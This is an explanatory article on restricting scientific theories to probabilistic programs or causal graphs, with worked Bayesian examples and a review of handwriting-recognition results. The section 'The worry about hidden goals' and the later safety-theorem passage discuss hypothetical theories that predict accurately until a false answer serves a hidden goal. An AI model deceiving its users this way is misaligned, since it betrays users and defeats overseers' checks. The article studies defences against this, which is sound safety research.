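# Probabilistic programs and causal graphs as required formats for scientific theories

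## Why require a theory to be a program or a causal graph

A learning system forms an account of how its data arose and uses that account to predict what comes next. Any such account counts as a theory, whether it is one line of algebra or a billion numbers inside a neural network. The theories a system may consider make up its hypothesis class, which the designer fixes before learning starts. The designer can admit any theory that predicts well, or can impose a restricted format, which requires every theory in the class to take a stated form that people can read.

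A scientific theory can be written as a probabilistic program or a causal graph. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, and so defines a probability distribution over data. A causal graph is a diagram of named variables, with arrows that run from direct causes to effects and never form a loop. Some theories can be written in either format. For example, a theory of wet lawns could be a graph with arrows from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass", or a short program that randomly chooses whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, then uses both to work out whether the grass is wet.

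The main competitor to programs and causal graphs is the neural predictor, a neural network trained to predict data with no requirement that its internal workings be readable. It turns inputs into probabilities through layers of arithmetic, and training adjusts the weights, which are the numbers in that arithmetic, until the predictions fit the data. Each setting of the weights is also a theory, but nobody can tell what that theory is by looking at the weights.

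### How a learner weighs theories

Bayesian learning starts from a prior, which gives each theory a probability before any data arrive. The data then reweight the theories. The posterior of a theory $T$ is its probability after the learner has taken the data $D$ into account. It is proportional to the prior times the probability that the theory gave to the data:

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')}$$

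Many priors favour short theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a safer kind of AI, uses one in which every extra bit of description halves a theory's probability.

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between a sure payment and a gamble with a higher average payout, and the hypothesis class contains only two theories. Under the coin-flip theory, the person gambles half the time, and under the payout theory, 80 per cent of the time. The payout theory takes one more bit to write down, so its prior is 1/3 and the coin-flip theory's is 2/3. The person then gambles twice, takes the sure payment once, and gambles again. That sequence has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024 under the payout theory and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under the coin-flip theory. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives posteriors of about 0.45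 for the payout theory and 0.55 for the coin-flip theory. The payout theory fits the choices better but is still less probable, because four choices are too little evidence to outweigh the prior. After forty choices in the same proportions, its posterior would be about 0.99.

To predict the fifth choice, a Bayesian learner averages the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability, instead of using only the most probable theory. The probability that the person gambles is then 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.5, or about 0.64. Bengio and colleagues want this averaging for safety. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a learner that commits to a single explanation may ignore the warning. A realistic hypothesis class contains too many theories to list, so practical systems approximate the average.

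Researchers usually score predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the theory gave to what happened. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. On the four choices above, the payout theory scores 0.57 and the coin flip 0.69. Researchers compute the score on held-out data, which the learner did not see during fitting, because a flexible enough theory can memorise the data it was fitted to. Small differences can matter. An advantage of 0.01 nats per choice, averaged over a thousand choices, means that one theory gave the whole record about 22,000 times the probability that the other did.

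### The worry about hidden goals

A hypothesis class that includes every program a computer can run also includes programs that simulate agents. Such a program might predict accurately until a false answer would better serve the simulated agent's goal, and then give the false answer. It could still score very well on past data. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a posterior that includes theories with hidden directives, and trace the concern to a 2016 argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Requiring a readable format is one proposed defence, because the goal then has to appear somewhere in the text of the theory, where a reader or a checking tool has some chance of finding it.

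Bengio and colleagues also expect the prior to help against theories that contain a hidden goal. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" would cut a theory's prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and elaborate goals would probably need many more bits. This penalty is weak on its own, because ten bits is 6.9 nats, and a theory that predicted better than its rivals by 0.01 nats per observation would make up the difference in about 700 observations. The argument therefore also depends on their claim that computation spent on a hidden goal leaves less for prediction and so worsens the fit. They say the threat needs more research.

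### What the proposals ask for

The 2025 proposal describes Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model generates theories of the observed data, roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. Bengio and colleagues require the theories to consist of logical statements, in natural or formal language, that combine into causal models.

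The requirement applies to theories but not to inference. In the example given, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while strong play takes a large neural network. The inference machine is also a neural network, and its quick answers are expected to stay mostly uninterpretable unless a user keeps asking for more detailed explanations. The format allows opaque components in theories as a last resort. If the world model finds no compact theory, it may write the parameters of a specialised machine-learning predictor into the theory, but the prior then penalises the result for its length.

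They claim that a system of this kind can be much more interpretable than a single large network fitted end to end, and predict as well or better. But they had no experiment at that scale to support the claim, and they acknowledged that existing methods for sampling causal theories had worked only on short theories in narrow domains.

Bengio has continued the work at LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation, and the design has changed. An undated white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, splits the system into a generator, which proposes explanations, and a neutral estimator, which assigns the probabilities. The fullest statement of the current design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Every variable in it is a statement that is either true or false, and a sentence serves as its name,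 for example "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". A hypothesis about the world is a program. Given any variable $v$, the program returns an equation

$$v = f_v(\mathrm{pa}_v, \eta_v)$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_v$ stands for the direct causes of $v$ and $\eta_v$ for independent random noise. The variables are far too many for anyone to list their equations, which is why a program has to produce them on demand. Each hypothesis is thus a program and a causal model at once, though observation alone may not settle which way its arrows point.

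LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a preparatory step that sorts all the training text into factual statements, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, and communication acts, which record only that a certain source said a certain thing. If a source wrote that the Earth is flat, the data record that the source wrote it. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. If a million web pages repeated the claim, the system would learn about the people who write such pages.

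In the 2026 design, a neural network called the Predictor approximates the Bayesian average over all these readable hypotheses. A second component, the Explainer, can propose a few latent statements that bear on a question, optionally arranged as a chain or a graph. The Predictor judges how probable each statement is, and the system averages over several such sets to reach its answer. But the Predictor can also answer directly, without the Explainer, so any single answer may come without a readable hypothesis. This makes the format looser in practice than the white paper suggests, where Fornasiere and colleagues write that "predictions must flow through an interpretable structure".

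The main safety theorem of the 2026 paper also does not depend on anyone reading anything. It bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any given level of training error, among randomly initialised networks. The other is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is small because serious harm would require a rare, coordinated pattern of errors across many answers, and that training cannot multiply it by much because the training signal never depends on a prediction's effects in the world. They cannot compute either number. Readable explanations play a supporting role, since a goal hidden in the Predictor should appear either in the Explainer's statements or as a coordinated pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs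 the network cannot put into words might never surface. The paper presents a design and proofs, but reports no trained system whose predictions anyone could score.

Another case for readable theories comes from safety engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, proposes that powerful AI systems meet the kind of standard that regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear plants. It calls for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI itself can stay opaque. The definition doesn't strictly require a readable world model either, but the paper says the world model should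 "ideally" be interpretable because people have to trust it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how much safety each would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which engineers test by checking that it assigns enough probability to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, someone has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 has no world model and instead requires safety in every possible world. Having language models write probabilistic programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how much auditing follows. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties with this approach.

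The difficulty matters because errors in the world model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one per cent over a hundred steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they allow that the two aims may sometimes conflict fundamentally. Their workaround is to have the world model list ways a person might behave, without assigning probabilities, and to require the verifier to prove that a plan is safe under every one of them. This keeps the model readable, but it no longer predicts which behaviour will occur, and the longer the list, the fewer plans can be proved safe.

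### What "inspectable" can mean

LawZero calls the predictions of Scientist AI "transparent, auditable and verifiable", and people often use "inspectable" to mean all of these. The word covers at least three properties, and a theory can have one without the others.

The parts of a theory may have names that tell a reader what they are supposed to represent, such as a node labelled "vaccination rate" in a causal graph of an epidemic. These names help only if the labelled quantities behave as the names imply. The 2026 design relies on a compression argument that if a variable's hidden meaning differed from its sentence, the variable would fit badly with the many paraphrases, measurements and contradictions that involve the same words. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption for experiments to test.

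Anyone can follow a ten-line program from input to output with a pencil, even if its variables are called a, b and c, but nobody can do that for a graph with a hundred thousand nodes, however well it is labelled. The expert audit at level 3 therefore works only for theories that are short or modular enough for someone to follow.

A machine may be able to check whether a theory has a stated property, for instance that a controller never orders a dose above some limit. This requires precise definitions of the property and of what the theory computes, but no person has to read the theory. Software can sometimes prove such properties of small neural networks. The proof establishes a fact about the theory, so whether the patient is safe still depends on how well the theory predicts patients.

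### Cost and benefit

Requiring a theory to be a program or a causal graph may make its predictions less accurate. The natural measure of this loss is the predictive gap, the difference in accuracy between the best readable theory and the best neural predictor on the same held-out data. Bengio and colleagues expect no gap, or one in favour of the readable theory. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a gap may be unavoidable for human behaviour. Neither group measured it, but psychologists and computer scientists have since compared readable theories with neural networks on large records of human choices.

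The other question is which facts about a system's future behaviour someone can establish with the program or the graph, but not by testing a neural predictor from the outside.

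## How a probabilistic program states a theory and is scored on data

A probabilistic programming language is a programming language with a few extra operations for handling uncertainty. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) uses a teaching language in which `sample` draws a random value from a stated distribution and `observe` conditions the program on data. Each `observe` line gives an observed value and the distribution it came from, so that runs of the program in which the data were improbable count for less. Inference then works out which values of the unobserved draws are probable given the data. The language's designers write the inference code once, for every program in the language, so a scientist only has to write down how the data might have arisen.

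Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two buttons, L and R. The person picks L and wins, picks L again and loses, picks R and wins, then picks R. One theory is that people repeat a choice that won and abandon a choice that lost, with occasional slips:

```
p = sample(uniform(0, 1))
for t in 2..4:
    if won[t-1]:  predicted = choice[t-1]
    else:         predicted = other(choice[t-1])
    observe(choice[t] == predicted, bernoulli(p))
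infer(p)
```

Here `p` is the probability that the person follows the rule on any one choice, and `bernoulli(p)` returns true with that probability. No outcome precedes the first choice, so the program predicts only the other three.

### Two programs for the same choices

Program A is the program above with `p` fixed at 0.9. Psychologists call the rule win-stay-lose-shift, and *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* fits a version of it to mice's lever presses.

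Program B assumes that people learn how good each button is. It stores a value for each button, starting at zero. After every choice it moves the chosen button's value halfway towards the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The halfway step is a learning rate of 0.5. It then turns the two values into a probability with a softmax rule, which for two options is

$$P(\mathrm{R}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(V_\mathrm{R} - V_\mathrm{L})}}$$

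The slope of 2 sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* uses the same kind of update and softmax to predict a player's next move in a game of wins, ties and losses. As code, Program B is:

```
value = {L: 0, R: 0}
for t in 2..4:
    last = choice[t-1]
    value[last] = value[last] + 0.5 * (won[t-1] - value[last])
    observe(choice[t] == R, bernoulli(logistic(2 * (value[R] - value[L]))))
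```

The probabilities that the two programs give to the person's actual choices are:

| Choice | Previous outcome | Program A | B's values for L and R | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L won | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.731 |
| R | L lost | 0.9 | 0.25 and 0 | 0.378 |
| R | R won | 0.9 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 0.622 |
| All three | | 0.729 | | 0.172 |

Most of the difference comes from the switch to R. After a win and a loss on L, Program B still assigns L a higher value than the untried R, so it gives the switch a probability below one half. The negative log-likelihood is 0.105 nats per choice for A and 0.587 for B, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip.

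The data favour A by 0.729 to 0.172, or about 4.2 to 1. If B's code is two bits longer and each extra bit halves the prior, the prior odds also favour A by 4 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 17 to 1.

A program's length in bits depends on the language it is written in. A program with prior probability $q$ has a code length of $-\log_2 q$ bits, so choosing a prior over programs is the same as choosing how to measure their length. Van de Meent and colleagues give the example of a small grammar that generates random arithmetic functions of $x$. Each function starts with one of four equally likely operations. Each of the operation's two slots then receives a digit with probability 0.4, $x$ with probability 0.3, or another operation with probability 0.3. The function $x - 6$ has a prior probability of 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.003, where 0.04 is the probability of the digit 6, so its code length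 is 8.4 bits. The function $x \times x - 6$ takes 13.9 bits, so it is about 44 times less probable.

These lengths depend on the language. In a language with a built-in operation for updating values, Program B could easily be shorter than Program A. A program's length in any two universal languages differs by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant may be thousands of bits. With only three predictions, a preference of that size would decide between the programs regardless of the data.

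### What free parameters cost

The theory behind Program A doesn't require `p` to be 0.9, so a researcher would normally leave it free and could then score the program at its best-fitting value. For this record that value is 1, which gives the data a probability of 1. Program B also improves if its learning rate and slope are free, but it can't give the data a probability above 0.5, because R's value is still zero at the switch and L's can't be below zero.

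Scoring programs at their best fit rewards flexibility, since adding a parameter to a program never makes its best fit worse. The marginal likelihood instead averages over the values that the parameters $\theta$ might have taken, weighted by their prior:

$$P(D \mid T) = \int P(D \mid \theta, T)\,P(\theta \mid T)\,d\theta$$

For Program A with a uniform prior on `p`, this is $\int_0^1 p^3\,dp = 1/4$. The program gets the same number if it predicts the choices one at a time and updates `p` as it goes. It gives the first prediction a probability of 1/2, because it has no data yet on whether the person follows the rule. The probability rises to 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two, and the product of the three probabilities is 1/4. A free parameter therefore lowers the score, because the program predicts badly while it's still learning the parameter's value.

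*Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* fits human choices with a more flexible rule that has two parameters, the probability of staying after a win and the probability of shifting after a loss. On the example record, the rule's best fit also has likelihood 1, but with uniform priors its marginal likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6. The second parameter lowers the marginal likelihood by a factor of 1.5 compared with the one-parameter version and does not improve the best fit.

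More data can reverse this. Suppose another person stays after all ten wins but shifts after only five of ten losses. The marginal likelihood is then about 1 in 326,000 with one parameter and 1 in 30,000 with two, a ratio of nearly 11 to 1 in favor of the two-parameter rule.

Averaging over a parameter can also raise a score above what a fixed value gives. If Program B keeps its slope of 2 but has a uniform prior on its learning rate, its marginal likelihood rises from 0.172 to about 0.200, because learning rates above 0.5 fit this record better. Against the version of Program A with free `p`, the odds are only 1.25 to 1, or 5 to 1 with the two-bit penalty. Much of the original 17 to 1 depended on choosing a good value for `p` in advance.

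The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior on the parameters. A uniform prior from 0.5 to 1, which assumes that nobody follows the rule less than half the time, raises Program A's score from 0.25 to 0.47 without changing the theory of how people choose. Held-out prediction depends less on the prior because the parameters are first fitted to the rest of the data. This is one reason to prefer held-out prediction when comparing programs with neural predictors, whose parameters rarely have a meaningful prior.

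### How inference works, and where it fails

The integrals above have exact formulas because they involve only a few coin flips with uniform priors, but most programs have no such formula. Probabilistic inference is intractable in the general case (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*). Practical systems therefore approximate, and van de Meent and colleagues describe four main families of methods.

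Importance sampling, in its simplest form, runs the program many times with values drawn from the prior and weights each run by the probability it gave to the data. Three runs of the win-stay program might draw `p` as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their weights are 0.008, 0.125 and 0.729, and the average, 0.287, is a rough estimate of the true marginal likelihood of 0.25. The method is easy to implement and works for any program that runs. But the chance that all of a run's values are reasonable falls exponentially with the number of values it draws. If a program gives each of twenty people their own parameter, and one draw in ten is reasonable for each person, only one run in $10^{20}$ is reasonable for all of them.

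Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one run and changes it a little at a time. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, the method replaces one random draw, reruns the program and compares the results to decide whether to keep the change. If `p` is now 0.5, a proposed move to 0.9 is always accepted, because the probability of the data rises from 0.125 to 0.729. The reverse move is accepted 17 per cent of the time. Over many steps, the chain visits each value roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Successive draws resemble each other, so a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a hundred independent ones. If two quite different explanations fit the data and everything in between fits badly, the chain may get stuck at one and never reach the other. The method also does not directly give the marginal likelihood, so comparing two programs takes extra work.

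Sequential Monte Carlo suits data that arrive in order, such as a series of choices. It runs many copies of the program and pauses them at each observation. It then discards copies that predicted the observation badly, duplicates copies that predicted it well, and continues. Like importance sampling, it estimates the marginal likelihood along the way. A simple implementation reruns every copy from the start after each pause, so its running time grows with the square of the number of observations. An implementation that can resume paused copies avoids this. The method works badly when a copy's fit to early observations is a poor guide to its fit to later ones. It also struggles with a parameter that the program draws once at the start, such as a person's learning rate, because after enough rounds of duplication only a few of the original values remain among the copies.

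Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It takes a family of simple distributions and adjusts their settings until one of them, $q$, is as close as possible to the posterior. The quantity it maximises is

$$\log P(D) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{posterior}\big)$$

where KL measures how far $q$ is from the posterior and is never negative. The result is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Van de Meent and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose version may need a million or more program runs before its approximation is good, although versions that can differentiate through the random draws need far fewer.

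Treating all the unknowns as independent, a common simplification, can also lead to the wrong ranking of theories. In Program B, the probability of the second choice depends only on the learning rate multiplied by the slope. Data of this kind can't distinguish a fast learner with a shallow slope from a slow learner with a steep one, and an approximation that treats the two parameters as independent misses the connection between them. If the bound is then looser for one program than for another, ranking the programs by it can put the worse theory first.

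A bad score may therefore reflect failed inference instead of a bad theory. In *RefineStat*, Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025) run seven checks on each program before comparing its predictions, and a program must pass at least five. The checks include whether separate chains agree and whether the draws are equivalent to a large enough number of independent draws. They also describe an error that such checks may miss, in which a program supplies a variance to a function that takes a standard deviation. The code can run, but it states a different theory from the one its author intended.

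### The main languages

In *Church* (2012), Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues showed that one inference procedure could work for any program in a general-purpose language. They built Church, which dates from 2008, on Lisp and used it for the wet-lawn theory, for grammars and for clustering data into an unlimited number of groups. They could define inference in a few lines of Church that run the program, keep the result if it matches the data, and otherwise start again. This method is exact but needs too many runs to be practical for most records. If a person follows the win-stay rule on 90 choices out of 100, Program A reproduces the exact sequence about once in $10^{14}$ runs. Goodman and colleagues also supplied a Metropolis–Hastings method, but said it was still too slow for typical machine-learning problems.

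Stan gave up some of this generality and made inference reliable enough for everyday statistics. A Stan program defines the logarithm of a probability as a function of its parameters. Stan uses the slope of that function to propose long moves that still land on probable values, a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In *Stan*, Carpenter, Gelman and colleagues (2017) use it to estimate a success rate from two successes in ten trials. Four chains of 1,000 draws were together equivalent to 1,776 independent draws and gave an average of 0.25, which matches the exact answer.

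The method needs slopes, so it can't sample a parameter that takes only separate values, such as the moment when a person changes strategy. The programmer has to add up all the possibilities instead, and Stan's *Latent Discrete Parameters* explains how. For a record of 1,000 choices, the sum has about a thousand terms if the person changes strategy once and about half a million if they change twice. The choice of program is also discrete, so Stan can fit a program that someone has written, but it can't move from one program to another as it moves between parameter values.

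Pyro, which Uber developed in Python, combines probabilistic programs with neural networks and large data sets. It relies mainly on variational inference and processes the data in small batches on graphics chips. In *Pyro*, Bingham, Chen and colleagues (2018) used it to rebuild neural models of handwritten digits and of music. Pyro added little time to training. One training step on the largest digit model took 10.2 milliseconds, compared with 7.7 in ordinary neural-network code.

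The probabilistic programming system Gen lets users write their own inference methods for a particular program instead of relying on a general one. Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) report in *Gen* that the system outperformed existing ones, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, on problems such as finding the structure of time series and estimating body pose from depth images.

### What the format rules out

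Church can represent any computable probability distribution, as Bingham and colleagues point out, and so can any other universal language. Every neural predictor that runs on a computer defines such a distribution. A rule that theories must be probabilistic programs therefore excludes very little if the language is universal. Someone could copy a network's weights into a long list, add a few lines of arithmetic, and submit the result as a program. In Pyro, even the copying is unnecessary because the program can call the network.

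Programs that simulate agents with goals also remain in the hypothesis class. One Church example is a planner in a game where moving on a red light risks being sent back to the start. Its goal is to be past position 5 when the game ends. The planner often moves on red near the start, where being sent back would lose little progress, and does so less often as it gets closer to position 5. The program is a few dozen lines long, and one of those lines states the goal.

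The actual restriction has to come from elsewhere, such as a domain-specific language, which offers only the operations suited to one kind of problem. A language whose programs could use only the last choice, its outcome and a biased coin would allow Program A and exclude Program B, which has to store values. It would also exclude any theory in which people remember more than one step, even if they do. The choice of operations amounts to a claim about the subject, and if that claim is wrong, no amount of data will correct it.

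A domain-specific language can also make inference easier. *Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) introduces Tali, a language for programs that generate tree-shaped data, such as nested expressions. Tali's type system accepts a recursive program only if each step of the recursion produces a visible part of the output. An observed tree then limits how many random choices could have produced it, which makes exact inference possible, and for many programs the marginal likelihood has a simple formula. The rule excludes programs that generate and discard trees until one meets some condition, since any number of discarded trees could have preceded the one in the output.

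A small language can still express very complicated theories. The arithmetic grammar has only digits, $x$ and four operations, but its polynomials can approximate any continuous function over a limited range if they are long enough. Excluding such long expressions requires a length limit. A hard limit of a few hundred symbols excludes lookup tables and lists of network weights, but it also excludes any true theory that happens to be long.

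Bengio and colleagues' prior is a softer limit. It penalizes a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each by about 11,000 nats, but an advantage of 0.01 nats per choice offsets this after about 1.1 million choices.

A length limit restricts a program's code but not what it does when it runs. A short program can train a large network on the data it receives and then predict from that network, without anything opaque appearing in the code. A time limit excludes this, along with long searches and programs that never finish. Goodman and colleagues define a program's distribution only if the program halts with probability one, and no general procedure can identify which programs do. But a time limit also excludes theories that are short to state but slow to compute, such as one in which people plan many moves ahead.

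The most direct restriction is to ban programs from calling trained neural networks. This excludes most of what makes Pyro and Gen attractive for prediction. The ban is hard to enforce on its own, because a neural network is only multiplication, addition and a simple nonlinear function, all of which anyone can write out by hand. It therefore also needs a limit on program length, and even then a network with a handful of units will fit.

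## Bayesian program learning on handwritten characters

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes Bayesian program learning (BPL), a method that uses a small language for describing pen strokes and recognised unfamiliar handwriting better than the neural networks of the time. Every theory in its hypothesis class is a short probabilistic program that draws one character, and the learner has to find the program from a single image.

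Bayesian program learning was tested on Omniglot, a data set of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, which range from Hebrew and Korean to scripts invented for television. Online workers copied the characters with a mouse or trackpad, and the website recorded their drawing movements as well as the finished images. Thirty alphabets, with 964 characters, form a background set from which a learner can acquire general knowledge about writing. The test characters come from the other twenty alphabets, and the learner is given only their images.

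### A program that draws a character

The first half of the program generates a character, such as "A", and the second half produces one drawing of it. In outline:

```
# the character
k = sample(number of strokes)
for i in 1..k:
    n = sample(number of sub-strokes, given k)
    stroke[i] = sample(n library movements, each given the last)
    relation[i] = sample(where stroke i starts, given strokes 1..i-1)

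# one drawing of it
for i in 1..k:
    path[i] = stroke[i] with motor noise, placed by relation[i]
image = ink along the paths, with pixel noise
```

A stroke lasts from when the pen touches the page until it lifts, and a sub-stroke is the movement between two brief pauses. The program picks each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 movements. The choice depends on the previous movement, which makes common sequences such as right angles more probable. The program then samples a size and five control points, which fix the exact curve.

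A new stroke can start at a position unrelated to the earlier strokes (34 per cent of the time), at the beginning of an earlier stroke (5 per cent), at its end (11 per cent) or somewhere along it (50 per cent). The probability that the third stroke starts at the end of the first is 0.11 × 1/2 = 0.055, because there are two earlier strokes to pick from.

To make a drawing, the program adds noise to the control points, sizes and starting positions, then rescales and shifts the whole character. A rendering routine lays ink along the paths, blurs it and allows for stray pixels. The output is a probability of ink for each pixel in a 105 × 105 image.

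Let $\psi$ stand for the character, $\theta^{(m)}$ for the pen movements in its $m$-th drawing and $I^{(m)}$ for the resulting image. The joint probability is then

$$P(\psi, \theta^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta^{(M)}, I^{(1)}, \ldots, I^{(M)}) = P(\psi) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)} \mid \theta^{(m)})\, P(\theta^{(m)} \mid \psi)$$

and the prior on characters is a product over the $\kappa$ strokes $S_i$ and their relations $R_i$:

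$$P(\psi) = P(\kappa) \prod_{i=1}^{\kappa} P(S_i)\, P(R_i \mid S_1, \ldots, S_{i-1})$$

Lake and colleagues specified this structure by hand and estimated its parameters from the background alphabets. They split the recorded pen movements at the pauses into about 55,000 sub-strokes and grouped these into the 1,250 library movements. They used simple counts to estimate the probabilities for the number of strokes, the order of movements and the starting positions, which are mostly near the top left. The pen recordings don't directly show relations or motor noise, so the team estimated these by fitting programs to 800 background images with provisional parameter values and then recalculating the values from the fitted programs.

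### From one image to a list of programs

A test image comes without a pen recording, so BPL has to infer the pen strokes from the image. Lake and colleagues found that general-purpose Markov chain Monte Carlo was slow and tended to get stuck on one way of drawing the character, so they wrote a search procedure specifically for this problem instead.

The procedure thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and turns them into a graph, with nodes where lines end or fork. A simulated pen walks the graph at random until it has covered every line. At a fork it tends to go straight on, with lifting the pen counted as a 45-degree turn and retracing a line as a 90-degree turn. The walks stop after 150 complete drawings or 100 distinct strokes. A second search divides the strokes into sub-strokes, and the procedure uses the prior to select the most promising candidates. An optimiser then adjusts the curves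 to fit the original pixels, and the procedure tries other stroke orders and directions. For characters with up to five strokes, it tries every combination, up to a maximum of 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840.

For classification, BPL keeps the five best programs $\psi_i$, each with a weight $w_i$ proportional to its probability. To judge whether a test image $I^{(T)}$ shows the same character as a training image $I^{(c)}$, it refits each program to the test image. The strokes and relations stay fixed while the noise can vary. Leaving out an average over small variations in each program, the score is

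$$\log P(I^{(T)} \mid I^{(c)}) \approx \log \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i \max_{\theta} P(I^{(T)} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \psi_i)$$

BPL also computes the score in reverse by refitting the test image's programs to the training image. If inference were exact, this would add nothing. Including the reverse score improved the results in pilot tests, so the approximation must be fairly rough.

The weights were also a problem, because thousands of pixels contribute to each program's probability, and a slightly better curve can make one program far more probable than the rest. In an example from *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, which describes the same group's 2013 version of the model, the second-best program scored 60 nats below the best, making it about 10²⁶ times less probable. New drawings based on such weights would nearly all come from one program, leaving almost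 none of the averaging that Bengio and colleagues want. Lake and colleagues attributed this imbalance more to the model than to the search. For drawing tasks, they replaced the weights with ones that depend only on rank, so that the best of ten programs gets 34 per cent.

### The 2015 results

Each classification question showed one image of a new character and 20 candidates from the same alphabet, with a single image of each. There were 400 questions from ten alphabets. Forty people answered ten questions each and got 4.5 per cent wrong, while Lake and colleagues report an error rate of 3.3 per cent for BPL. The difference, about 18 mistakes for people and 13 for BPL, is too small to show that BPL was better. The people also had no incentive to be careful.

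The neural networks made more errors than BPL. A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition, was trained to tell the 964 background characters apart and had an error rate of 13.5 per cent on the new ones. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0 per cent, with distorted copies of the background images as extra training data. With only five background alphabets to learn from, BPL's error rate rose to 4.3 per cent for one set of five and 4.0 per cent for another, while the convolutional network's rose to 24.0 and 22.3 per cent.

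Lake and colleagues also disabled parts of the model to see which ones mattered. Forcing each character into a single stroke raised the error to 14.0 per cent, and tripling the learned motor noise raised it to 11.0 per cent. But removing the learned preferences for particular movements, positions and relations raised it only to 3.5 per cent. So BPL's recognition depended on splitting characters into strokes and learning how much drawings vary, but hardly at all on which strokes the model treated as likely. *A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) is consistent with this. Its method splits characters into strokes, picks the candidate with the closest curves, and gets 7.75 per cent wrong.

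The other four tasks involved drawing. Judges saw pairs of human and machine drawings and tried to pick out the machine's, so 50 per cent accuracy means they could not tell them apart. For the parsing task, which involves working out how a person would have drawn a given image, they watched movies of the pen moving.

| Task | Judges' accuracy | Judges reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|
| New example of a character | 52% | 3 of 48 |
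| Parsing, shown as a movie | 59% | 6 of 30 |
| New character in the style of an alphabet | 49% | 8 of 35 |
| New character, no alphabet given | 51% | 2 of 25 |

In a control for the movie task, BPL's strokes appeared in random order and direction. Judges' accuracy rose from 59 to 71 per cent, so the model had captured something about how people move a pen. The learned preferences mattered more for generating characters than for classifying them. When BPL lacked these preferences, judges spotted its new characters in the alphabet task 69 per cent of the time.

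Some of the conditions made the tests easier to pass. People had three seconds to draw each invented character, because elaborate designs would have revealed which ones were human. For new examples of a character, the researchers set the size of the machine's drawings by hand to match a human's. The alphabet task probably didn't measure style, because judges still scored 49 per cent when Lake and colleagues assigned BPL's characters to the wrong alphabets.

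The basic model also needed an extension for the last two tasks. When no alphabet was given, judges identified the characters generated from its own prior 57 per cent of the time. The 51 per cent in the table comes from the extended version, which reuses whole strokes from characters it has already seen.

### What networks had matched by 2019

Researchers soon reported neural networks with error rates close to BPL's or lower, mostly on easier versions of the task. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of this work. Many researchers had adopted a version from 2016 in which the 20 candidates came from different alphabets, so they looked less alike. This version used 40 background alphabets instead of 30. It also rotated every background character by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counted each rotation as a new character, for a total of 4,800.

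To see how much this mattered, they retrained a prototypical network, which turns each image into a list of numbers and picks the candidate whose list is nearest. The table gives its error rates, in per cent, alongside others from the review.

| Model | Same alphabet, 30 background alphabets | Same alphabet, 5 background alphabets | Same alphabet, rotated characters added | Different alphabets, rotated characters added |
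|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.2 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 | – | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5 | 2.5 |

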